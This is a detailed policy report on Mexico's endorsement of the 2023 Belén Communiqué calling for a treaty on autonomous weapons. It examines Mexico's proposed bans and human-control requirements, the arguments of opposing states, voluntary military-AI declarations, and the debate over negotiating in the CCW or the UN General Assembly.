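# Mexico's endorsement of the 2023 Belén Communiqué on autonomous weapons

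## The Costa Rica conference and what the communiqué says

The Belén Communiqué is a short political document on autonomous weapons. Delegates from Latin America and the Caribbean, including Mexico's, adopted it at a conference in Belén, a canton near San José, Costa Rica, on 23 and 24 February 2023. They called for the urgent negotiation of a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. *Contribución de México al informe del Secretario General*, a paper the Government of Mexico wrote for the UN Secretary-General in 2025, states that the country reaffirmed its political commitment by attending the conference and by its "adhesión" (adherence) to the communiqué, whose name the paper spells "Belém".

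### Autonomous weapons and the talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Docherty (2023), in *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, a talk to the Costa Rica conference on behalf of Human Rights Watch, said that these systems select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. Unlike the operator of a remotely piloted drone, who picks a target and fires, the operator of an autonomous weapon switches it on and a sensor reading later triggers the strike. The operator may therefore not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when.

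The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely tied to the law of armed conflict, sees this as the source of the problem. Its May 2023 statement, *Autonomous weapons*, argued that this way of using force makes the effects hard to anticipate and control. Users then struggle to comply with international humanitarian law, which requires them to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm.

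States have never agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), a report in which the Secretary-General collected governments' views, shows that they disagree even about the name. Some want to include the word "lethal", while others object that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon. Several would exclude certain anti-aircraft and missile defences, which armed forces have used for decades without legal controversy. States also disagree about whether a weapon needs artificial intelligence to count.

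States have mostly debated autonomous weapons within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties whose rules on particular weapons are set out in separate protocols. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work, with delegations debating proposals and reporting to the parties. The group cannot make law, and the parties would have to agree to open negotiations.

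Under the CCW's consensus rule, a single country can block a proposal that every other country accepts (Human Rights Watch, 2025). In *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, published in Just Security a month after the conference, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch wrote that the last substantive agreement was a set of guiding principles in 2019, and that a handful of military powers, "notably Russia", had repeatedly blocked moves to negotiations since 2021. Varella (2023), in *CCW Report, Vol. 11, No. 1*, blamed Russia for the loss of substantive discussion in 2022 because it had insisted on an informal format for the group's first session that year.

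All three of these writers work for organisations that want a treaty, but the American position comes directly from the government. When asked about the communiqué in early March 2023, the US State Department (2023) replied that it was still "not the right time" to begin negotiating a binding instrument.

2022 ended without a negotiation. The CCW parties met from 16 to 18 November and decided on further work for the Group of Governmental Experts, which led to two one-week sessions in March and May 2023 (Group of Governmental Experts, 2023). Varella described the group's task for the year as intensifying its deliberations, which is much less than drafting a treaty.

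### The conference

Costa Rica, which describes itself as an unarmed democracy, hosted the meeting with the Foundation for Peace and Democracy (FUNPADEM), a local non-governmental organisation. Project Ploughshares' announcement, *Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, places the meeting in Belén de Heredia, while many reports and the Mexican government place it in San José.

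The Costa Rica conference was the first regional meeting of governments on autonomous weapons. According to Docherty and Wareham, nearly every country in Latin America and the Caribbean sent representatives, and 13 more countries sent observers: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Russia and the United States, whose resistance had mattered most in Geneva, therefore attended but had no say in the outcome. The Philippines was more supportive. It had already proposed a binding protocol with Latin American partners, and its delegation looked forward to "a resounding declaration", according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Costa Rica Regional Conference on the Social and Humanitarian Impact*.

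The conference also included Caribbean states that had no representation in the CCW talks in Geneva. *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023), by Article 36, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on weapons, counts their participation among the meeting's main achievements, along with making political work outside the CCW normal. Mexico was working both inside and outside the CCW. On 20 February its delegation had urged an online GGE consultation to look for common ground among the proposals, and at the conference it welcomed the possibility of action in other UN bodies.

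Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke by video and pointed out that nine years of attempts had failed to produce a regulatory framework (The Tico Times, *Latin America warns of the urgent need for autonomous weapons legislation*, 2023). The president of the ICRC, Spoljaric Egger, asked for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those "designed or used to target humans directly", with strict limits on all others (*ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, 2023).

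She also appealed to the region's record, noting that many of the states present had helped bring about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and the Arms Trade Treaty, and had helped stop the CCW from adopting a weaker standard that would have undercut the ban on cluster munitions. She wanted the delegates to make a strong regional commitment to negotiate and adopt a treaty.

### The text

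Costa Rica attached the full communiqué to its submission for the Secretary-General's 2024 report. The attached English text is a translation from Spanish and differs slightly from the English version that circulated in 2023. Eight lettered paragraphs set out the reasoning, and four numbered actions follow.

The Belén Communiqué begins with a general statement that new technologies "pose concrete challenges to international peace and security" and make it less clear what part people will play in war. Two paragraphs later, it lists the harms the delegates wanted to prevent: displacement, the injury and death of civilians, and the destruction of civilian objects. It mentions no particular weapon, war or government. Costa Rica was much more concrete when it wrote for itself in the United Nations report, warning that criminal groups could use such systems to protect drug shipments, control territory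 and attack the police, none of which the communiqué mentions.

The delegates saw an "urgent need for new prohibitions and regulations", guided by international law and grounded in "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". The last phrase is from the Martens Clause, although the delegates did not name it. Wareham (2025), in *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explains that under the clause, those principles still protect civilians and combatants where no specific law on a topic exists. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so a government can use the clause to answer the argument that whatever no rule forbids is allowed. Wareham goes further and holds that the clause legally obliges states to take ethical concerns into account, while the delegates used it as a reason to write new rules.

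They also invoked the UN Charter, human rights law and humanitarian law, and called for "developing and strengthening the international legal framework". Docherty and Wareham read those words as acknowledging that existing law has limits. That seems right, since there would be little reason to strengthen a framework that was already adequate.

The communiqué's central idea is meaningful human control. The delegates called it "paramount to maintain" this control, to prevent the further dehumanisation of warfare and to ensure that individuals and states are accountable for what happens. The term means that people understand and influence a weapon enough to decide on its use of force and be accountable for it, but the communiqué does not define it.

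A later United Nations report records governments' views on what meaningful human control might involve. People would need enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to keep its use lawful. They would limit its tasks and targets, and the duration, area and scale of its operation, and they would be able to change its mission or shut it down. Several states added that nominal human input, which makes no material difference to the choice of target, is not enough. Another view in the report is that the focus on meaningful human control is not useful and that no single standard would be appropriate.

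The middle paragraphs mostly describe earlier efforts. States of the region had taken part in the GGE, and a group of states had presented elements of a normative framework and a draft "protocol VI" to the CCW. Some had joined a statement by 70 states at the UN General Assembly in October 2022. The delegates recalled that the region had proclaimed itself a Zone of Peace in 2014. They also cited the UN Secretary-General, three UN special rapporteurs, the ICRC and scientists among those who had repeatedly called for a binding instrument.

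They themselves recognised the need for such an instrument in the last lettered paragraph, with "prohibitions and regulations to guarantee meaningful human control". This means a ban on the worst systems and restrictions on the others. The ICRC supports the same approach and says the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons.

The four actions are:

1. to work together for "the urgent negotiation" of a binding treaty, one that contains both "prohibitions and regulations" on autonomy in weapons;
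2. to commit to active participation, so as to advance common positions for those negotiations;
3. to keep up and strengthen cooperation with international organisations, civil society and academia;
4. to continue discussions within the region on possible recommendations, for use in the CCW "and other multilateral forums".

Those last four words are the only reference to negotiating venues beyond Geneva, and some readers gave them a lot of weight. Amnesty International welcomed a "decision to work in alternative forums" in *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023). The delegates had made no such decision, and their sentence puts the CCW first and doesn't name the other forums.

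The delegates left much else open. The communiqué sets no timetable, though the Secretary-General has since urged a 2026 deadline. It doesn't list banned weapons, and it includes neither of the two bans that Spoljaric Egger had asked for. *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law*, by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN, suggests that the signatories would like an outright ban on systems that target humans. Some of them surely would, but the only evidence in the communiqué is the word "prohibitions". The delegates also didn't define the weapons they wanted to regulate, and wrote throughout of "autonomy in weapons systems". That phrasing probably made it easier for about thirty governments to agree in two days.

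### What endorsement means, and how many states gave it

Mexico joined a political statement when it endorsed the communiqué. A treaty binds a state that has formally consented to it, usually by signing and then ratifying it. The communiqué, by contrast, has no signature page or ratification procedure, and it creates no legal duty. Its four actions all concern diplomacy and do not restrict the weapons that Mexico's own armed forces may develop, buy or use.

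Even as a political promise, the communiqué is worded more softly than most accounts suggest. The delegates "acknowledge the need for further actions to" collaborate, commit and so on. Read strictly, they acknowledged a need to commit rather than committing. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Stop Killer Robots Global Meeting Showcases Campaign's Strength* describes the participating states as "committing to" collaborate. The ICRC kept closer to the text in March 2023, saying the states had "collectively acknowledged the need" for urgent negotiation. The difference matters less for Mexico, which treats its adherence as a political commitment, than it might for a government that wanted to back out.

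Sources differ on how many states adopted the communiqué. The Tico Times, Article 36 and UNA-UK all give 33. The ICRC counted 32 in May 2023, although its president said 33 in a speech excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints*. Docherty and Wareham wrote "over 30". *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023), a press release on Scoop, credits 33 states with the call but names only 29 regional participants. That list includes Mexico but omits Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

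The communiqué does not settle the matter, because it does not list its adopters and refers only to "the delegates of the Latin American and Caribbean States". The most likely explanation is that 33 is the number of states in the region. The regional agency for the prohibition of nuclear weapons, OPANAL, also has 33 member states, according to Mexico's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Communiqué of the Member States of OPANAL* (2024), and the 29 named participants and four absentees add up to 33. If so, the delegates spoke in the name of all 33 states although only 29 sent someone, which would fit the reports that "nearly every" country attended. An official attendance record could still prove this wrong. Both figures include Mexico.

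## Mexico's case for a binding treaty

### What Mexico said in Costa Rica, and before

The public record of Mexico's remarks at the conference is one sentence in a Just Security article by Docherty and Wareham, which names Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago among the states that welcomed pursuing the issue in several forums, above all the UN General Assembly or the Human Rights Council. No text or recording of the speech seems to be public, and neither does the delegate's name, though the Foreign Ministry's archive may hold them. By contrast, the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs put its statement online, and Peru named its two delegates, according to Andina's *Peru participates in conference on social, humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons* (2023). The sentence about Mexico is second-hand, and Docherty and Wareham wanted to move the issue out of the CCW, so they had a reason to notice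 remarks that supported doing so.

Mexico's earlier papers are better evidence of what it wanted. In an undated survey, Human Rights Watch listed Mexico among 30 countries that had called since 2013 for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, meaning those that lack meaningful human control. In 2021, the Group of Governmental Experts was due to consider "possible recommendations" on a "normative and operational framework" for the CCW's next review conference (Human Rights Watch, 2021). Brazil, Chile and Mexico responded in June with a joint paper titled "Elements for a Future Normative Framework Conducive to a Legally Binding Instrument" (Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, *Areas of Alignment*, 2021). It covered ethical, humanitarian and legal concerns. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *Momentum towards a new legal framework*, praised the three states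 for detailed recommendations centred on meaningful human control.

The three then worked as a bloc. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) lists about twenty joint interventions between 2 and 8 December alone. Mexico also belonged to a larger group with Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg and New Zealand. Ireland spoke for all seven in August on the human element in the use of force, and their joint written contribution for the autumn session appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2021).

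The group ended 2021 without agreeing on any recommendations. Mexico signed two papers the following year. The first, Chile and Mexico's *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022), reworked the 2021 proposal without Brazil as a co-author. It dropped the words "conducive to" from the title and proposed the content of a treaty.

The second, Argentina and 22 other states' *Working paper* (2022), had more modest demands and far more backing. The 23 states included Austria, Belgium, Switzerland and nine Latin American countries. They expressed "deep disappointment" at the outcome of 2021 and asked the group to commit to prohibiting autonomous weapons that are "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal requirements". For all other autonomous weapons, states would agree on limits to the type of target and to the duration, area and scale of use, and ensure that a human operator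 could intervene and switch the weapon off. The 23 states accepted voluntary measures as a complement to international rules but not as a replacement, though they did not use the words "legally binding". They warned that the CCW would only remain a viable forum if it produced a substantive outcome.

In 2022, Mexico had 22 partners on the substance of new rules, but only Chile joined it on a paper that openly set out elements of a treaty. Six months later, the Belén Communiqué combined the demands for new rules and a treaty, with the support of most of the region. Mexico could endorse it without changing its position.

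### Three objections to autonomous weapons

Mexico's 2025 paper for the UN Secretary-General, which cites the country's adherence to the communiqué, is mainly about military artificial intelligence in general, and much of it is favourable. Mexico accepts that AI could help with peacekeeping logistics, disaster response and, under human control, even command decisions. But it considers autonomous weapons incompatible with international humanitarian law. The paper states three objections in a line each. A submission Mexico made a year earlier, printed in the 2024 United Nations report, gives much of the reasoning behind them.

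Mexico's first objection is that these weapons exclude human judgment from critical decisions on the use of force. This objection is moral and would apply even if the weapons never made a mistake. In 2024 Mexico called the risk of machines making life-and-death decisions "alarming".

The second objection is that autonomous weapons replace the assessment of context that military operations require. Mexico argued in 2024 that technical or operational indicators would replace the qualitative judgments on which the legality of an attack depends, in complex, changing situations. New Zealand noted in the same report that a combatant can very quickly become *hors de combat* (out of the fight through surrender or injury), and that recognising this takes detailed judgment. A sensor may register much the same thing before and after the change.

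Unlike the moral objection, this one depends on what machines can do, so better technology could weaken it. In *Intervención de México en el debate temático sobre “Otras medidas de desarme y seguridad internacional”* (2025), a speech to the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2025, Mexico responded to the claim that autonomous weapons would protect civilians by selecting targets better. It said this argument reaffirms a vision of more efficient militarisation instead of a preventive approach to conflict. This reply concerns priorities and does not dispute that such weapons might kill fewer civilians, so it is unlikely to persuade a government that believes they would. In the same speech, Mexico asked for investment in AI that would improve compliance with humanitarian law, which suggests it thinks machines could be of some use for that purpose.

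Mexico's third objection is that autonomous weapons weaken accountability. In 2024 it argued that weapons should operate within a chain of command, because having a commander allows a court to attribute violations to someone and prosecute war crimes. On Mexico's account, the state is separately responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not a weapon is autonomous, so individual guilt is the harder problem. Criminal law generally looks at what a person knew or intended, and a commander who activated a weapon in good faith may not have known what it would hit. Mexico proposes requiring that legally accountable people always make the decisions to deploy, activate or override a weapon.

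Mexico's 2024 submission also describes security risks that have little to do with how well any single weapon works. Autonomous weapons could make it easier to resort to force, cause unintended conflicts and speed up an arms race. The 2025 paper also mentions misuse by non-state actors.

### What the treaty would contain

Mexico would ban weapons systems whose technology:

1. cannot distinguish between military and civilian targets;
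2. cannot apply the principle of proportionality to collateral damage;
3. has no mechanism for cancelling an attack that turns out to be improper;
4. causes unnecessary suffering or superfluous injury.

Most of the rules Mexico wants in a treaty are already law. Mexico acknowledged this in 2024, when it wrote of a need "to reiterate the existing prohibitions". In 2022, 23 states had described weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law as "de facto already prohibited". This raises the question of why a treaty is needed.

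Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already obliges attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Mexico's third criterion would turn that duty on people into a requirement for the weapon, so that a state could not field an autonomous weapon without some means of calling it off. Another reason for a treaty is that each state currently reviews its own new weapons. New Zealand pointed out in 2024 that these reviews have no common standards and that states do not have to share the results. Two governments can apply the same general principles to the same system and privately reach opposite conclusions.

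Mexico also prefers a treaty to a declaration or a code of conduct. It argued in 2024 that treaties give a sense of commitment and certainty that other instruments do not, that only treaties ensure the truly equal participation of all states, and that they prevent a patchwork of national rules. Its history supports this preference. Mexico was in the core group behind the conventions on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, as its delegation recalled in *Intervención de México en el debate temático sobre armas convencionales* (2025). But in the same speech it deplored the decisions of several countries to leave those conventions, and such withdrawals limit the certainty a treaty can give.

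Bans are half of the design. Mexico also wants the treaty to guarantee meaningful human control over critical activities, which the communiqué demanded without defining. Mexico did much of that work in 2024, when it set five requirements:

- The weapon operates within appropriate limits, including limits of time and space.
- People approve decisions when they know the operational context and understand the situation well enough.
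- Nothing changes the parameters of the mission without human verification.
- People can monitor the system constantly, and can stop and deactivate it while it is operating.
- The human decision is substantive and not merely nominal.

The last requirement is the hardest to check, because a soldier who approves every target on a screen within seconds is still formally in control. Mexico stresses that involving a person does not by itself make a weapon lawful.

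Finally, the treaty would need effective mechanisms for implementation, monitoring and accountability. This is the least developed part of the proposal. In describing the treaty, Mexico does not specify who would do the monitoring, whether inspectors could examine a weapon's software, or what would happen to a state that broke the rules. Its diplomats want drafting to start anyway. Speaking for Mexico in New York, Buenrostro Massieu (2025) called for a legally binding instrument "without delay or preconditions" (*Intervención de la Emb. Alicia Buenrostro Massieu*).

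### One weapon, four criteria

A small aircraft could circle for two hours above a square of countryside, compare the shape and heat of each vehicle below with a stored profile of one type of tank, and dive on any that matches. It would carry an ordinary anti-tank warhead, and nobody could contact it after launch.

In 2024 Mexico listed AI-based technology among the essential elements of an autonomous weapon. If the aircraft matched vehicles by a few fixed rules, its manufacturer could argue that it contained no AI and that the treaty did not apply. The definition from a UN special rapporteur that Mexico cites in the same passage does not require AI. This example therefore assumes that the aircraft uses a trained image classifier, so that the question does not arise.

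Two of the four criteria are clear in this case. The aircraft has no mechanism for cancelling an attack, so Mexico would ban it. The manufacturer could fix this with a radio link and an abort command, although Mexico does not say whether a link that the enemy can jam is good enough. The aircraft meets the criterion on unnecessary suffering, which depends on the warhead, because an ordinary anti-tank warhead raises no new issue.

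Proportionality is more difficult. This principle prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The aircraft can recognise a tank, but it cannot detect a family sheltering beside it or assess how much destroying the tank matters to the battle. Read literally, Mexico's criterion excludes the aircraft because the technology itself cannot apply the principle, but this reading would also exclude nearly every other autonomous weapon. New Zealand described proportionality as "in essence a human decision-making process" that is difficult to reduce to codable instructions. On a more generous reading, the commander applies the principle before launch by choosing an area without civilians, and the aircraft only carries out the decision. Mexico's texts do not settle which reading is right, and the two lead to very different treaties.

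The result under the first criterion depends on what "cannot distinguish" means. An aircraft with a good classifier passes if it only has to tell a tank from a bus. It has a serious problem if it has to tell a lawful target from an unlawful one, because a profile shows what a vehicle is but not what it is doing, and a tank whose crew is trying to surrender looks like any other tank. Mexico's 2024 wording covers this case, since it requires a weapon to distinguish active combatants from those *hors de combat*. The shorter 2025 list mentions only military and civilian targets.

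The two versions also differ in the verb. The English text of 2024 would prohibit systems that "do not distinguish", while the Spanish text of 2025 has "no pueda distinguir" ("cannot distinguish"). A classifier that works in sunshine but fails in fog can distinguish, but does not do so on a foggy day. The 2024 text is a UN translation from Spanish, so it would be unwise to infer much from the difference, but negotiators would still have to choose between the two wordings.

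They would also need to decide how many mistakes are too many, which is awkward because the share of a classifier's matches that are wrong depends on where it is used. In a hypothetical case, the classifier might recognise 90 per cent of tanks and mistake 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks. Over a desert with ten tanks and ten civilian vehicles, it would pick out, on average, nine tanks and 0.1 civilian vehicles, so about one match in ninety would be wrong. Over a district with ten tanks and a thousand civilian vehicles, it would pick out nine tanks and ten civilian vehicles, so more than half of its matches would be wrong.

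"Cannot distinguish" is therefore hard to apply to a weapon by itself, because whether this aircraft distinguishes well enough depends on where someone sends it. Mexico's list of bans refers to the technology, not the place. The requirements for human control address this problem much better. Limits on the operating environment would keep the aircraft out of the crowded district, and a commander who properly understood the situation would know about the thousand vehicles.

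### The Red Cross alternative

The ICRC would divide banned weapons from regulated ones differently. In its June 2026 paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, it calls for the same two bans as its president did in Costa Rica, on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target humans directly. It also specifies the limits it would place on other autonomous weapons, which cover the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

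The imaginary aircraft does not target humans directly, although there are people inside a tank. Its predictability is debatable, since the ICRC warns that AI, especially non-deterministic AI, makes weapons much less predictable. The aircraft would have a fair chance of passing if engineers had tested its classifier and then frozen it, but not if the classifier kept learning during the mission. If the aircraft passed, the restrictions would apply, and they would directly cover its use in the desert and in the crowded district. The ICRC thus reaches a similar result to Mexico's rules on human control, without first having to decide whether the machine "can" distinguish.

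The proposals differ more if the aircraft targets people. The ICRC would ban it for that reason, however accurate it is. Under Mexico's four criteria, a government could still argue that its system reliably tells fighters from civilians, which would restart the dispute about error rates. Mexico's 2024 wording on combatants *hors de combat* would make that argument difficult to win, but it does not amount to a ban. The gap is surprising because Mexico's first objection is to machines making life-and-death decisions.

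Mexico is closer to the ICRC on unpredictability than its short list suggests. It signed the 2022 paper that called for a ban on insufficiently predictable weapons, and in 2024 it wanted to prohibit systems that are "not sufficiently understandable, predictable or explainable". Only the 2025 list leaves this out. Mexico does not present its criteria as an alternative to the ICRC's, and in the 2025 paper it backs the ICRC's call for treaty negotiations.

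Mexico's approach has one diplomatic advantage, because its bans follow duties that most governments already accept and are therefore awkward to oppose in principle. By contrast, a ban on all anti-personnel systems would require armed forces to give up systems they may consider lawful. The draft elements under discussion in Geneva also lack such a ban. Article 36 considers it critical for protecting civilians but does not expect it to be added in the near term.

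## The case against a new treaty, and the dispute over where to negotiate

Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against, as Edwards reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (2026). But the opponents include the United States, Russia and Israel. All three argue that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

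### Whether existing law is enough

Opponents of a new treaty accept that existing law limits autonomous weapons. In its 2024 submission to the United Nations, India listed what the Group of Governmental Experts had agreed by consensus a year earlier. The group agreed that humanitarian law applies fully and that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with it. It also agreed that states should, "when necessary", set limits on targets and use like those in the 2022 paper that Mexico signed. A government that opposes a treaty can therefore say that it has already accepted much of what Mexico wants. But "when necessary" lets each state decide when those limits apply.

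The United States bases its case on experience with older weapons that select and engage targets, such as the Aegis and Patriot air defence systems. The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Britain proposed draft articles that explain how existing law applies. Under these articles, combatants may rely on a machine to select targets if they do so in good faith, on the basis of the information available at the time and with due diligence.

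This argument works well for part of the earlier example of the tank-hunting aircraft. A commander who knowingly sent it over a district with a thousand civilian vehicles would already be breaking the law. The harder case is a commander who trusted test results that turned out to be wrong, and this case underlies Mexico's objection about accountability. The opponents' best reply is that a pilot who bombs the wrong building because of bad intelligence may not be guilty of a crime either, and that nobody proposes a new treaty to cover pilots for that reason.

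Israel makes a more technical argument, that no rule of international law requires human control over weapons. It says control, predictability and reliability can help armed forces obey the rules but are not rules themselves, and that basing prohibitions on them would be a mistake. It also objects to judging a weapon by its capabilities without considering where and how people will use it. This last objection is a good criticism of Mexico's four proposed bans, but not of its requirements for human control.

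Britain sees no gap either, because humanitarian law applies to any technology. Even so, it says no state should develop weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement", and it uses the phrase "meaningful human control" to describe its own policy. The United States avoids that phrase and prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment", because it thinks focusing on control would obscure the real problems.

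Russia goes furthest, seeing no convincing grounds for any new restriction and considering even "rules of conduct" premature. It also denies that the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience, which the Belén Communiqué invokes, are a sufficient basis for limits on weapons. Russia accepts that it must be possible to intervene and switch a weapon off, but it would allow "an upper-level control system" to do this instead of a human operator, so one machine could supervise another.

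The Red Cross disagrees with all of them and says the law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of autonomous weapons. A dispute in Geneva in 2024 supports its view. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes how Mexico, Austria, Pakistan and others argued that existing law rules out weapons whose effects nobody can explain or trace to a responsible person. The United States replied that they were confusing compliance with the practices that help to achieve it. These governments all accept the same law, yet they could not agree whether it prohibits a whole class of weapons. A treaty could settle that, but so could the "authoritative statement" on existing law that Britain has proposed, if states agreed on one.

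### Definitions and precision

Russia and Türkiye want states to agree on a definition before they discuss any rules, according to Palayer and Bruun. Their caution is reasonable, because a loosely worded ban could cover existing air defences. But Russia's proposal is very narrow, covering only fully autonomous uncrewed weapons "other than ammunition" that operate without any operator involvement. The owner of a tank-hunting aircraft that destroys itself when it strikes could call it ammunition and escape the rules.

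Most other states think a working description is enough to begin with. Ireland would describe what a weapon does rather than how it is built, because technical definitions go out of date. Most delegations supported such a description in 2024, but the group still failed to agree on it. Under the consensus rule, a state that insists on a definition first can also block every proposed definition.

Some states argue that autonomous weapons may kill fewer civilians because they are more precise. Russia points to mistakes that human operators make because of their mental or physical state. The United States says that weapons with "smart" features can strike with less risk to civilians than weapons without them, and Britain expects better and faster decisions. India says that the technology could improve compliance with the law, and that stigmatising it could harm developing countries, which stand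 to gain from its civilian uses.

None of these four submissions includes casualty figures. The named American examples are air defences, which mostly fire at aircraft and missiles, so their success is weak evidence of how autonomous weapons would perform on a street full of cars. A missile that hits exactly the vehicle its sensor selected can also still kill a family if the sensor misidentified that vehicle.

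### The voluntary alternative

Japan told the United Nations that the world needs "effective rules" rather than legally binding provisions. It thinks rules will be effective only if states with advanced technology help to write them and agree to them by consensus. A blunter version of this argument is that a treaty without the main military powers would bind only countries that do not build the weapons.

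Two voluntary texts appeared in The Hague on 16 February 2023, a week before the meeting in Costa Rica. One was the call to action that closed the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), hosted by the Netherlands. It invited governments to develop national frameworks for using military AI responsibly. The other was a US draft, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Its premise is that military use of AI "can and should be ethical, responsible". By November it contained ten measures. According to a US military news page from Joint Base San Antonio, these include giving AI systems well-defined uses, testing them throughout their service life, making them auditable, and having senior officials review the most consequential applications. Both texts cover military AI in general, and neither bans any weapon.

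This route has been faster. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from a Washington think tank, acknowledges that the American declaration was neither a treaty nor a detailed framework, but argues that it reflected a growing consensus that would make military AI safer. Nine months after its launch, 45 other states had endorsed it. By March 2024 the total was 54, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). A decade of talks in Geneva had not produced even a definition of autonomous weapons.

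The claim that voluntary texts can include the military powers has held up less well. China endorsed the Dutch call but not the American declaration, an absence Wang noted in the South China Morning Post. At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in 2024, 63 states adopted a "Blueprint for Action", but China, India and Israel attended without joining, and the organisers had not invited Russia. The official list of endorsers for REAIM's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names and does not include the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel. Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye did endorse it, so some significant military powers still support voluntary texts, including governments that resist binding rules.

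Mexico is not among the endorsing states listed in the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). That list dates from November 2023 and grew afterwards, so it shows only that Mexico was not an early endorser. Mexico is also absent from the A Coruña list. It is unclear whether Mexico endorsed the Dutch call or the Seoul blueprint. Its 2025 paper on military AI mentions neither, which is weak evidence that it did not.

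The Belén Communiqué did not prevent Mexico from endorsing voluntary standards. The Dominican Republic, which also took part in the Costa Rica conference, endorsed the American declaration, and Chile, Ecuador and Panama endorsed the one from A Coruña. These governments evidently thought they could support voluntary standards while asking for a treaty.

Mexico's 2025 paper says that without clear international law and multilateral consensus, nobody should read the word "responsible" as validation or tacit acceptance of the use or development of AI-enabled autonomous military capabilities. It adds that responsibility must be tied to legality and accountability. The paper does not name the American declaration or the REAIM texts, but both initiatives have "responsible" in their titles.

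Mexico objects to the word "responsible" because a government that promises to use a weapon responsibly has assumed that it may use the weapon at all, and Mexico says this is not true of some autonomous weapons. The word can also mean either careful or answerable, and an army could test a weapon with great care while nobody answered for the deaths it caused. If a treaty had already banned the worst systems, Mexico would have much less reason to fear that standards for the remaining ones legitimised all autonomous weapons.

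### Staying in the CCW or leaving it

Governments that want new rules also disagree about where to negotiate them. Italy wants a new protocol with prohibitions and regulations, and considers the CCW by far the best forum for it because its parties include the main developers of military AI. Switzerland told the United Nations that no other forum seemed better placed. Russia, Israel, India and the United States also defend the CCW, and warn that other processes would duplicate or fragment the work. Their support is less persuasive than Italy's, since a state that opposes a treaty has a reason to prefer a forum where it can veto one.

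Russia used that veto again in November 2026 to block formal negotiations, as Stanciuc reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). The UN General Assembly can decide by vote and includes all 193 UN members, roughly a third of which, including several Caribbean states, are outside the CCW. Palayer and Bruun add that many states like the Assembly because they can raise ethics, human rights and regional stability there, while the Geneva talks concentrate on humanitarian law. Mexico, which was open to other venues in 2023, made its own fragmentation argument in 2025, saying that states should not separate autonomous weapons from the wider UN discussion of military AI.

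Earlier treaties provide evidence for both sides. In 1996, after talks in the CCW had produced only restrictions on anti-personnel mines, Canada invited willing governments to write a ban elsewhere. They finished in fourteen months, and more than 160 states eventually joined. Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions in 2007, and a treaty was ready for signature the following year. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Yet the two bans seem to have affected some countries that never accepted them. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared, and the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016.

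The war in Ukraine has since shown how limited that effect is. Russia has used both kinds of weapon there, and the United States supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban. They feared Russia, which had never joined the ban, and this is the danger that defenders of the CCW describe.

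The nuclear ban is the best example of both the General Assembly's power and its limits. The Assembly voted in 2016 to open negotiations, and 122 states adopted the treaty in July 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. The Arms Trade Treaty is more encouraging. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus, the Assembly adopted it by vote in 2013, and China, which had abstained, joined in 2020.

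Autonomous weapons are probably more like mines than nuclear warheads in that many countries could acquire them. Honduras told the United Nations in 2024 that it already had "basic autonomous weapons systems", but did not say what they were. A treaty among countries that do not build advanced weapons today could still affect what they buy or build later. The comparison with mines is discouraging for inspection, however, because inspectors can count and destroy mines, while a software update might make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing its appearance.

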